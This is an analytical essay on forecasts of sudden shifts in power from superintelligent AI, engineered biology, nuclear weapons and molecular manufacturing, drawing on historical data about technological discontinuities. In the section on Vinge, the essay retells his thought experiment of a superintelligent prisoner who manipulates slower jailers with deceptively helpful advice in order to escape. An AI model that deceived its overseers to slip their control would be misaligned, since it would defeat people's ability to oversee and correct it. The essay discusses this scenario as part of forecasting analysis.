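# Sudden breaks in intelligence and power from AI, biology or physics, and how far forecasts of them can be trusted

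## What is claimed, and the words needed to discuss it

A sudden break is a change in who is most capable, or who can do the most harm, that happens faster than the people it affects can respond. Writers have predicted such breaks from AI that is more intelligent than its makers, from biology (engineered germs, bacteria built from mirror-image molecules, embryos selected for intelligence) and from physics and engineering (nuclear weapons, factories that assemble goods atom by atom, computers that could break today's encryption). Nuclear weapons have arrived, but the others have arrived only in part or not at all. Much of the dispute about them is over how far to trust predictions of events with few or no precedents.

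In its strongest form the claim runs like this. One discovery could, within months or a few years, give a single group an ability that nobody else can match or block, or give almost anybody the means to kill on a vast scale, and people already understand enough about how this would happen to prepare for it. That is really four claims stacked together:

1. A large jump in capability is possible.
2. The jump would turn into power over other people, or over whether they survive.
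3. Rivals, defenders and governments could not respond in time.
4. Somebody can know all this beforehand, well enough to act on it.

Some of these four claims can be true while others are false. An invention can astonish everyone without changing the balance of power. It can also shift power but leave rivals a decade to catch up. The first three claims can all be true of a break that nobody foresaw, in which case they were of no use to anyone. Evidence for the first claim is usually the easiest to collect, because somebody can run an experiment, and it is tempting to treat that as evidence for the other three.

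### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is a sentence in an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, published a year after the mathematician's death, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not go on as people know them. This is a weak basis because Ulam was paraphrasing, it is unclear from his sentence which of the two men put it that way, and the remark gives no mechanism or date.

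*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, gave both a mechanism and a date. Vinge took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered the creation of a superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. He listed four ways to create one: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date on the hardware trend. He suspected that joining people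 to computers would be easier than building a mind from nothing.

Vinge also argued for the second and third parts of the claim. He imagined a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he wrote, the prisoner would surely think of advice that sounded helpful to the jailers but would also set the prisoner free. Speed might even be a smaller advantage than better thinking, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years may never arrive at a human insight. Vinge expected no timely response to work, because a government that banned the research would only ensure that someone else got there first. These are thought experiments, and Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow the event itself.

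The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a sudden break that requires no superior mind. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the knowledge would have leaked or the ban would have failed abroad, and they would have ended up confiscating everyday materials such as glass.

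The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means that states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every small group, that there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and that among so many people a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade.

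Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This is a cautious conclusion, yet he thinks general protection against black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some scenarios would have to be in place before anyone has made the invention.

### Fast growth, sudden breaks and power

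Adaptation time is the time that rivals, defenders or institutions need to restore a balance after a new capability appears. Calling a change "sudden" only makes sense in comparison with this time, so technology can grow very fast without a sudden break if those affected keep up. Bostrom notes that the European inventions behind ocean travel and overseas conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. European shipbuilders had improved their ships over generations, but the peoples those ships reached had no such time to adapt.

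A discontinuity is narrower than a sudden break. It is a single step on a measured technical trend, and its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to cover that step. If phone batteries gained half an hour of life each year and next year's model gained five hours, that would be a ten-year discontinuity, but it wouldn't alarm anyone. A sudden break can also happen without a discontinuity, if a smooth curve is steep enough and the institutions facing it are slow.

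This second possibility worries MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), whose *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes perhaps the most careful recent case for the strong claim. They think it likely that AI will drive a century's worth of technological development in less than ten years, while people and institutions run at their old speed. They compare this to replaying the century from 1925 to 2025 with all its technology, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As a real example, they point out that in 2020 the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. They say this was possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. This is only one case, but a rule of that sort can add weeks to a decision, and a delay of weeks matters much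 more if a break unfolds over months than if it takes years.

The word "singularity" suggests something stronger than either kind of break. In mathematics it can mean a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that it would be harder for AI progress to follow such a curve than recent models borrowed from economics imply. He also points to a neglected intermediate class of growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before but the curve never reaches infinity. The four-part claim doesn't require infinite growth, and growth of this intermediate kind could easily be too fast for a parliament to keep up with.

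Intelligence alone brings power slowly, if at all. The cleverest person in an office seldom runs it, because someone else controls the budget, the premises and the right to sign contracts. Something similar holds for a superhuman intellect that needs laboratories, raw materials and other people's consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science far more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Bostrom's student with the battery is the opposite case, a person of ordinary ability with enormous power to destroy. Anyone who predicts a sudden break from machine minds or cleverer children therefore has to argue hard that greater intelligence would lead to power. With an engineered plague, the power is close to given, and the hard part is showing that someone could make the plague.

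How long an advantage lasts depends on diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others. A decisive lead is an advantage so large that rivals can no longer resist it or catch up. Quick diffusion prevents a decisive lead, but when the capability is a weapon that anybody can use, quick diffusion is itself the disaster. Sharing a discovery widely could therefore be prudent in one field and reckless in another.

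### Speculation and forecasts

"Someone will slip on those steps one day" is a speculation. It rests on a mechanism (the steps ice over) but gives no date or probability. "There is a one in five chance that someone slips on them before the end of January" is a forecast, because anybody can check in February whether someone did. The speculation may well be the wiser remark, and a sensible person would salt the steps because of it. But nobody can ever show it to be wrong, so a person who makes many such remarks builds up no record for others to judge.

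Good came close to a forecast when he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge at first wrote only "within thirty years". He then recalled a complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for thirty years, and wrote more specifically that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still a few years away. But Vinge gave no test for the event, so people could disagree in 2031 about whether it had happened. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions, avoids some of this problem by including a test in the question. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, its question about the first general AI system requires, among other things, that the machine reliably pass for human through two hours of hostile questioning in text,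 images and sound.

A speculation can also become a serious possibility. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) begin *From AGI to ASI* by observing that, in about a decade, building human-level AI has stopped being "far-fetched speculation". Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which is trying to build it, so they know the work from inside and are not neutral about it.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. A single dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated. Calibration alone is not very useful, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which days are likely to be wet.

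Von Neumann's case shows how hard it is to judge a forecaster without a written record. His friend Ulam says that most of his guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about its military course, were "amazingly correct". After the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, but none came. Ulam wondered whether von Neumann had taken too rational a view of history, perhaps under the influence of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. He may have, but if "extremely likely" meant 90 per cent, even a well-calibrated forecaster would be wrong one time in ten. Without a full list of von Neumann's predictions, nobody can tell whether this was one of those expected misses or a sign of poor judgement.

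The last term is the base rate, which is how often an event of a given kind has happened in comparable past cases. A couple who expect their new kitchen to take six weeks should ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took before considering what is special about their own. For sudden breaks, it is hard to decide which past cases are comparable. Breaks are extremely rare among all inventions ever made. They are less rare among inventions that opened up a new way to kill large numbers of people, but that list is too short to support a percentage. Bostrom observes that no human civilisation seems to have been wiped out by its own inventions, and attributes this to luck. A sceptic can answer that such a long record of survival is some evidence that civilisation-destroying inventions are scarce. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because most past inventions were things like ploughs and looms,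 which posed no such danger, and because a civilisation destroyed by its own invention would not be around to report it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even when someone sees a break coming, the warning may be of no use, a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, raised in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that while people can still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes the same problem as an "evidence dilemma" for governments dealing with AI. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

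Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. Genus and Stirling think the many writers who cite him have neglected this advice. For example, a country that relies on many small power plants can change course more cheaply than one that has spent its money on a few giant ones.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, covers about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks, and finds that the dilemma is real but far from disabling. Regulators coped well when a technology was new but harmed people in a familiar way. A new kind of engine, for example, still gives off exhaust, which chemists understand. Regulators also coped with nuclear power and aviation, whose accidents are hard to predict, because a modest number of competent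 operators could build in many layers of precaution. The bad cases were mostly those in which scientists had yet to discover how the harm happened, as when chemists found that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer. On this evidence, an unfamiliar mechanism of harm predicts delay better than an unfamiliar technology does.

That is only partly encouraging. In the typical success, millions of polluting cars were on the roads before the rules caught up, and the article concedes that this counts as success only if the delay causes no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The strong claim about sudden breaks is that there will be no time to catch up. Its defenders therefore have to act early, and to justify that they need the knowledge that Collingridge said would be missing at that stage.

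### Five questions for every case

The four parts of the claim are easier to keep apart with a fixed set of questions.

1. What is the mechanism? It should be possible to list the steps from discovery to effect, and to say which of them anyone has actually carried out.
2. How sudden was or would be the step? Where a measured trend exists, the answer is a number of years of earlier progress. Elsewhere the interval between first demonstration and first use has to do.
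3. Who gains? A lead for one state or one company is a different danger from a weapon within reach of any graduate student, and the remedies can pull in opposite directions.
4. How long do others need to respond? Rivals copy, defenders build protection and legislatures pass laws, each at a different speed, and the slowest of them may be the one that matters.
5. What was said beforehand, and how precisely? A date and a probability are worth more than a vivid scenario. The confident denials belong in the record as well, next to the warnings.

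## Nuclear fission, and how rare such jumps have been

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of physics upsetting the balance of power. At the start of December 1938, nobody knew that a uranium nucleus could split in two. Less than seven years later, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with one bomb each, and for four years after that no other country had an atomic bomb. Historians have studied the documents for decades, so we know fairly well who predicted what and how long others took to respond.

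### Predictions before fission

The best-known early prediction is H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes a war fought with "atomic bombs" in 1956. The bombs go on burning after they land, battlefields stay radioactive for years, and the survivors give up nation states for a world government.

Wells drew on the work of the chemist Frederick Soddy. He dedicated the book to Soddy's *Interpretation of Radium* and acknowledged that long passages came from its eleventh chapter. Soddy had worked with Ernest Rutherford on radioactivity, and knew from the steady heat of radium that atoms hold far more energy than any fuel. Neither Soddy nor Wells had a way to release it quickly. So Wells hardly counts as an outsider who beat the experts, because he relied heavily on one of them. Winston Churchill, another outsider, wondered in 1924 about "a bomb no bigger than an orange"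 that could wreck a block of buildings. According to the website Ornaverum, the historian Graham Farmelo traces that image to Wells too.

*Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report of the British Association's meeting, records that Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion there on 11 September 1933. Two days later, *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that he had dismissed as "moonshine" the hope that splitting atoms would release the energy of nature. In a fuller version of the remark, he applied the word only to hopes of using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". He was right about the means of 1933, since the machines used far more energy than they got out of the few atoms they split, but the unqualified claim was proved wrong within ten years. People remember the short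 version, which is a good reason to keep the exact words of a forecast.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Berlin, remembered the short version, and it annoyed him into thinking. American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to the next day, 12 September, at the corner of Southampton Row and Russell Square in London. A neutron, a particle that James Chadwick had discovered the year before, has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, those two could strike two more nuclei, and the reaction would keep itself going. In his recollections, *England 1933*, Szilard says he had read Wells's novel shortly before leaving Berlin without supposing that it might come true. (His memory was not perfect, since he dates the novel to 1933, nineteen years too late.)

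The society adds that the concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in December 1942, which is generous. In an interview recorded by Web of Stories, a colleague of Szilard's recalls that Szilard first bet on beryllium, because the atomic weights then available were inaccurate, and that his experiments on it failed. For five years he had the idea of a chain reaction but no element that he knew would sustain one. He still thought the idea dangerous enough that he patented it in 1934 and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

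In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and almost certainly split some of it, but they concluded that they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack objected in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed up her suggestion. If they had, several governments could have started work on a bomb before the war.

### Chain reaction and critical mass

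In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium atoms are a little over half as heavy as uranium atoms. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out over Christmas that the uranium nucleus had split, and that each split released an enormous amount of energy for a single atom. Other physicists soon found that each split also released two or three neutrons, which made uranium the element Szilard had been looking for to sustain a chain reaction.

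Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another. Starting from a single split, the *n*th round has about *kⁿ* splits. If *k* is 0.9, the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, the eightieth round has about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Each round takes about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second.

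In a small lump, most neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, so *k* stays below 1. A lump twice as wide has four times the surface but eight times the volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount of material at which *k* reaches 1. It is a true threshold because below it there is not even a small explosion.

Some writers on AI use nuclear energy as an analogy for a sudden jump in machine intelligence. Katja Grace works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for clues about AI. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) points out that the analogy is about the threshold at which a pile of uranium quickly goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive, not about how much better the first bomb was than earlier explosives. These two jumps are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for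 the other.

### How the experts changed their minds

Early in 1939 Szilard wanted his fellow physicists to keep their fission results secret. By his account, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" because he saw only a remote possibility of a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. He did not dispute the odds, but he and Fermi disagreed about what a ten per cent chance of a catastrophe obliges people to do. Fermi's estimate is one of the few pre-war statements precise enough to score, though the chain reaction's success doesn't prove it was bad.

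A chain reaction was still a long way from a bomb. Niels Bohr, perhaps the most respected nuclear theorist alive, worked out that the easy fissions came mainly from uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. According to Edward Teller, Bohr said that nobody could separate enough of it without turning the whole country into a factory. Calculations of the critical mass for ordinary uranium gave figures in tons. The letter that Szilard helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt in August 1939 described a bomb that would be carried by boat and destroy a port, because it might be too heavy for an aeroplane.

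A memorandum by two refugees at the University of Birmingham changed this. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls asked what would happen if somebody had a lump of pure uranium-235. Using a formula Peierls had worked out the year before, they estimated that a pound or two would be enough for a bomb. That was much too low, but the true amount was still small enough for an aircraft to carry, so they were right that such a bomb was practical. They had also turned a question about physics into one about industry, because a country now had to build a plant large enough to separate a few kilograms, a problem that a government at war could solve by spending money.

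Frisch and Peierls also predicted that no shelter would withstand the bomb, that the wind would spread its radioactivity, and that it would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. They thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of another one, which described nuclear deterrence five years before the first bomb existed. They gave no probabilities, but they gave reasons, and other people could check their arithmetic.

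The British committee that examined the memorandum reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The first bomb took about a year and a half longer. That was still a very good forecast for a large building project, and it helped persuade the Americans to take over the work on a far larger scale. German physicists had meanwhile told their government that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, which was correct for Germany given what it was prepared to spend.

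Some experts kept doubting until the end. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, told Harry Truman in 1945 that the bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. He was an expert, but his experience was with chemical explosives. When Bohr visited the American project, he is said to have told Teller that he had been right all along, because the Americans had turned their whole country into a factory.

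### Four years alone

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki on 6 and 9 August. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. Americans had made many estimates of how long this would take, and the earliest were among the most accurate.

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, wrote that any country with good scientific and technical resources could reach the American position in three or four years. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the bomb project, gave estimates of up to twenty years. In 1946 American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. It repeated those dates on 20 September, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested its first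 bomb, while other officials were still analysing radioactive dust that an American aircraft had collected over the Pacific.

Bush and Conant reasoned from the physics, which was the same in every country, while Groves reasoned from ore and factories, which he thought the Soviet Union lacked. He had bought up much of the known uranium, and he underestimated how much the Soviets would find in central Europe and at home. He also didn't know that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing them the design. Historians usually credit the spies with saving the Soviets a year or two. But the most valuable secret was that a bomb could work at all, and everyone learned that on 6 August 1945. As early as 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had noticed that Western journals were no longer printing papers on fission, guessed why, and written to Stalin.

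Governments sometimes overestimate their rivals too. At the end of the 1950s, the Americans predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but satellite photographs then showed only a handful.

### What the lead was worth, and how long controls took

For Japan the bomb was as sudden as a break can be. Its government had three days between the first bomb and the second, and surrendered within a week of the second. (Historians still argue over how much of this was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet declaration of war, which came between them.)

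The monopoly helped the United States much less against the Soviet Union. Between 1945 and 1949, Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and Soviet forces blockaded Berlin for almost a year. This was partly because the United States had so few bombs. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* cites the researcher Chuck Hansen's count that the United States had built nine by the end of its tests in the summer of 1946 and had exploded five of them. The remaining four could have done terrible harm, but they could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the stockpile was above a hundred by 1950, but the monopoly was over by then.

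Churchill claimed in 1949 that only the bomb had kept western Europe from communist rule. He may have been right, but the claim can't be tested, because we don't know what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had not had the bomb. The American lead was never decisive, because it ended before the United States had enough weapons, or enough willingness to use them, to stop the Soviet Union from catching up.

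The Soviet Union had its own bomb four years after Hiroshima, but international rules took between twelve and twenty-five years. In June 1946 the Americans proposed that a United Nations body should own all dangerous nuclear activities, but they would give up their own bombs only once the system was running. The Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and within months the talks had stalled. An international inspection agency followed in 1957, then a ban on most kinds of nuclear test in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. By then Britain, France and China had the bomb too.

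The controls may still have done some good. In 1963 President Kennedy spoke of the possibility that fifteen to twenty-five countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. His warning may have been wrong, or it may have helped prevent that outcome by pushing governments towards the treaty. It is hard to tell which, as with almost every prediction of disaster that people act on. The expense of the large plants each new nuclear state needed also limited the spread and kept the weapons with governments, unlike in Bostrom's imagined case, where any student could make a bomb out of glass and a battery.

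### Measuring the jump

AI Impacts measures the technical step by relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match the blast from one kilogram of an explosive. Early gunpowder had a value of about 0.5, and by the early 1940s the best chemical explosive had reached nearly 2. "Fat Man", the Nagasaki bomb, had a value of about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb rather than just its explosive.

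At the old rate of progress, that jump would have taken roughly 5,600 years. Going from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings over about a thousand years, or about 500 years per doubling. Going from 2 to 4,500 is a 2,250-fold increase, which is just over eleven doublings.

AI Impacts calculates about 7,000 years, and the difference comes entirely from rounding. It measures the trend from the year 800 to 1942, which is 1,142 years instead of 1,000, and uses 1.85 instead of 2 for the best chemical explosive. This makes the old trend slower, with slightly less than two doublings over a longer period, so the same jump equals more years of progress at the old rate. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) gave an earlier estimate of 6,000 years. Measuring only from explosives later than gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years.

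All of these estimates assume that explosives improve by doubling. If they improved by equal amounts instead, the old trend would have added 1.5 in a thousand years, and a gain of 4,500 would have taken three million years. The number of years depends heavily on which curve is assumed, so an estimate shouldn't be much more precise than "thousands of years".

There was no similar jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that making one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. Including a share of the cost of the whole wartime project raises the bomb's figure to $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough. The cost of a bomb is what the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral just before take-off, and the price of TNT leaves out the casing and everything else in an ordinary bomb. Still, they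 don't suggest that nuclear explosive was cheaper than TNT in 1945. The bomb changed the balance because one aircraft could now do what had taken hundreds.

### Ten jumps in 37 trends

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports AI Impacts' attempt to find out whether the atomic bomb was an unusual case. Over several years, its researchers looked for discontinuities in 37 technological trends (38 by another count in the same article). For each new record, they calculated how many years of progress at the old rate it represented and subtracted the years that had actually passed. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be meaningful.

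Ten events passed that test with jumps of more than a century. Another five, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, passed with jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too short or too noisy for the jumps to be remarkable. Grace expects many small errors in the data, but says she would be surprised if the list of clear jumps gained or lost more than three entries.

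These are the ten. The sizes are AI Impacts' estimates, and the last column is a judgement about who gained power over whom.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress | Effect on the balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | About 8,500 | None known |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 | None |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,085 | None, as the cable soon failed |
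| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,335 | Some, shared by both ends of the cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | About 230 | Very little |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | About 350 | None at the time |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 | None |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | Large, with a four-year monopoly |
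| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Large, but the rival caught up in under two years |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for loss of all electrical resistance | About 140 | None |

By this measure a pyramid was a bigger jump than the atomic bomb.

The most instructive failure is the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel apparently made it so large because he thought such a ship would be good. An explosion on its maiden voyage killed six people. Its owners never filled the holds, and after years of losses they sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable. The estimate that it came 400 years early also depends on the choice of curve. The size of British warships had been growing faster and faster, along a curve that would have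 reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. But a curve that heads for infinity can fit past data well and still be useless as a forecast. This one implied ships of unlimited size within about ten years, but by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty.

Many famous inventions caused no clear jump on the measures AI Impacts tried. Penicillin caused none in deaths from syphilis, and the printing press caused none in the number of books, although book production then began to grow faster. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Explosives fit this pattern. By 1960 the best bombs were about five million times as powerful per kilogram as TNT, after ten more doublings in fifteen years.

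### Why the bomb was such a large step

Grace (2015) lists four things that could explain the size of the nuclear jump: a new physical phenomenon, heavy spending, late understanding and a threshold. The first is probably the most important. Grace explains that chemical explosives rearrange the outer parts of atoms, while nuclear explosives change the nucleus, which typically releases about a hundred thousand times more energy for the same weight. Almost nothing falls between the two. By her figures, a kilogram of TNT holds 4.6 megajoules and a kilogram of uranium about 80 million megajoules.

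That cannot be the whole explanation, because new technology usually starts out bad. The first jet-powered cars to beat ordinary ones were only slightly faster, although jets can go far faster. Grace argues that the first atomic bomb could not have been weak, because nothing happens below the critical mass. A commenter on her article replied that weak nuclear explosions are possible, so the threshold explains less than it seems to. The extreme cost of the material may have mattered as much, since nobody wanted to use it in a poor prototype.

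The American project cost around $23 billion in 2018 money, which must have been a steep rise in spending on explosives research. There was no long period of small budgets and small bombs, perhaps because people understood so late that nuclear weapons were possible. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, even physicists did not generally think such weapons possible a few years before the first one, and once governments took the idea seriously, they judged it worth a significant share of national income. The discovery also came just before the largest war in history, which Grace treats as a coincidence.

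None of these explanations gives a reliable rule for spotting the next case. The superconductor was also a surprise from basic physics, but the eight trends in the survey that were closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. The *Great Eastern* involved no new phenomenon. Some of the jumps were predictable, though. A ballistic missile must travel very fast to cross an ocean, so the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Anyone who plotted rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have predicted this. A similar plot for explosives in 1937 would not have revealed the coming jump, because the science behind it had not yet been discovered.

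### From jumps to a base rate

Of the trends that AI Impacts studied, 32 per cent had at least one clear jump of more than a century. That is not a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers found trends by asking for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for graphs with abrupt steps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges that the result is probably heavily skewed towards large jumps. The project's main page, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), treats the figure only as a "loose upper bound" for similar trends.

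Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had suggested cases for the survey, tried to avoid this problem by taking fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had no interest in discontinuities. After reading about each one, he judged that 19 had a jump, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 per cent of the list. He then assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four in fifty, or 8 per cent, which he rounded to about 10 per cent.

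The assumed third is the weak point of this estimate, but it can be checked against a small sample. A researcher on the AI Impacts survey replied that it had covered eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought that seven of them plausibly had big jumps, and the survey had confirmed three. Three-sevenths of 24 per cent is about ten per cent, which roughly matches the estimate based on a third, although seven cases are weak evidence. Sempere also admits that someone looking for discontinuities may see too many of them. For technologies that do have a big jump, he puts the chance of it happening in any given year at about one per cent.

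These are rates for discontinuities, and sudden breaks are rarer. In the table, only the nuclear bomb and the intercontinental missile clearly changed who could do the most harm, and the missile did so largely because it carried the bomb. The survey's results suggest a reason, since jumps were most common in product features that are nice to have but not the main point, such as the size of a ship. Trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, against 0.7 for all other trends. Competitors have usually already taken the small steps toward improvements that many people badly want, so it is easier for one determined engineer to get far ahead on something few people care about, without gaining any power by it.

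If about one technology in ten has a large, clear jump, and one or two such jumps in ten shift the balance of power, then perhaps one or two technologies in a hundred produce a break through such a jump. This estimate is rough, because the first figure is a guess and the second comes from ten hand-picked cases. It also leaves out breaks that came without a jump, like the gradual improvement of European ships that ended in the conquest of the Americas.

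## Molecular manufacturing, a predicted break that has not come

From the 1980s on, a group of engineers expected another physical invention to upset the balance of power as completely as the atomic bomb had. They wanted machines that would join molecules one at a time under computer control and could build copies of themselves. Nobody has built one. But the prediction came with detailed designs, and a Nobel laureate attacked it in print over twenty years ago, so we can check how both sides have done.

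### Factories that build factories

The idea goes back to *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in 1959 (reprinted in 1992). He described a field in which people had done little but could in principle do an enormous amount. He proposed using factories to build smaller factories, and so on until the machines were small enough to arrange atoms.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, turned this into a programme and called it nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described "assemblers", devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where the designer wants. A chemist normally mixes vast numbers of molecules and relies on some of them to collide the right way round. An assembler would instead join molecules at one chosen spot after another until it had built a solid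 object with every atom in a known place. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists the book's promises, including manufacturing without pollution, something close to immortality and colonies across the solar system.

Drexler's more technical *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a factory that could sit on a desk. Tiny arms would join molecules into parts, and conveyors would carry the parts to larger arms, and so on up to products that a person could pick up, including another factory. Such a factory should be fast because shorter arms have less distance to cover. If two arms move their tips at the same speed but one is a millionth as long, it finishes each movement in a millionth of the time. Each arm handles parts in proportion to its own size, so a kilogram of tiny arms would process a million times as much material per second as a kilogram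 of large ones. Friction and heat would reduce that advantage in real machines, but it could still be very large.

For military power, copying matters even more than speed, because it would remove the shortage of weapons that limited the American atomic monopoly. Suppose a factory can copy itself in a day. If energy and raw materials last, one factory becomes about a thousand after ten days and about a billion after thirty. Its owner can then switch them all to making weapons, while a rival who started a month later would have only one factory. Drexler wrote in 2003 that, in a competitive world, failing to develop the technology would amount to "unilateral disarmament". That follows if the factories work as he described. But a spy who stole a single factory could start copying it the next day, whereas the Soviet Union still needed years of building after Klaus Fuchs handed over the design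 of the bomb.

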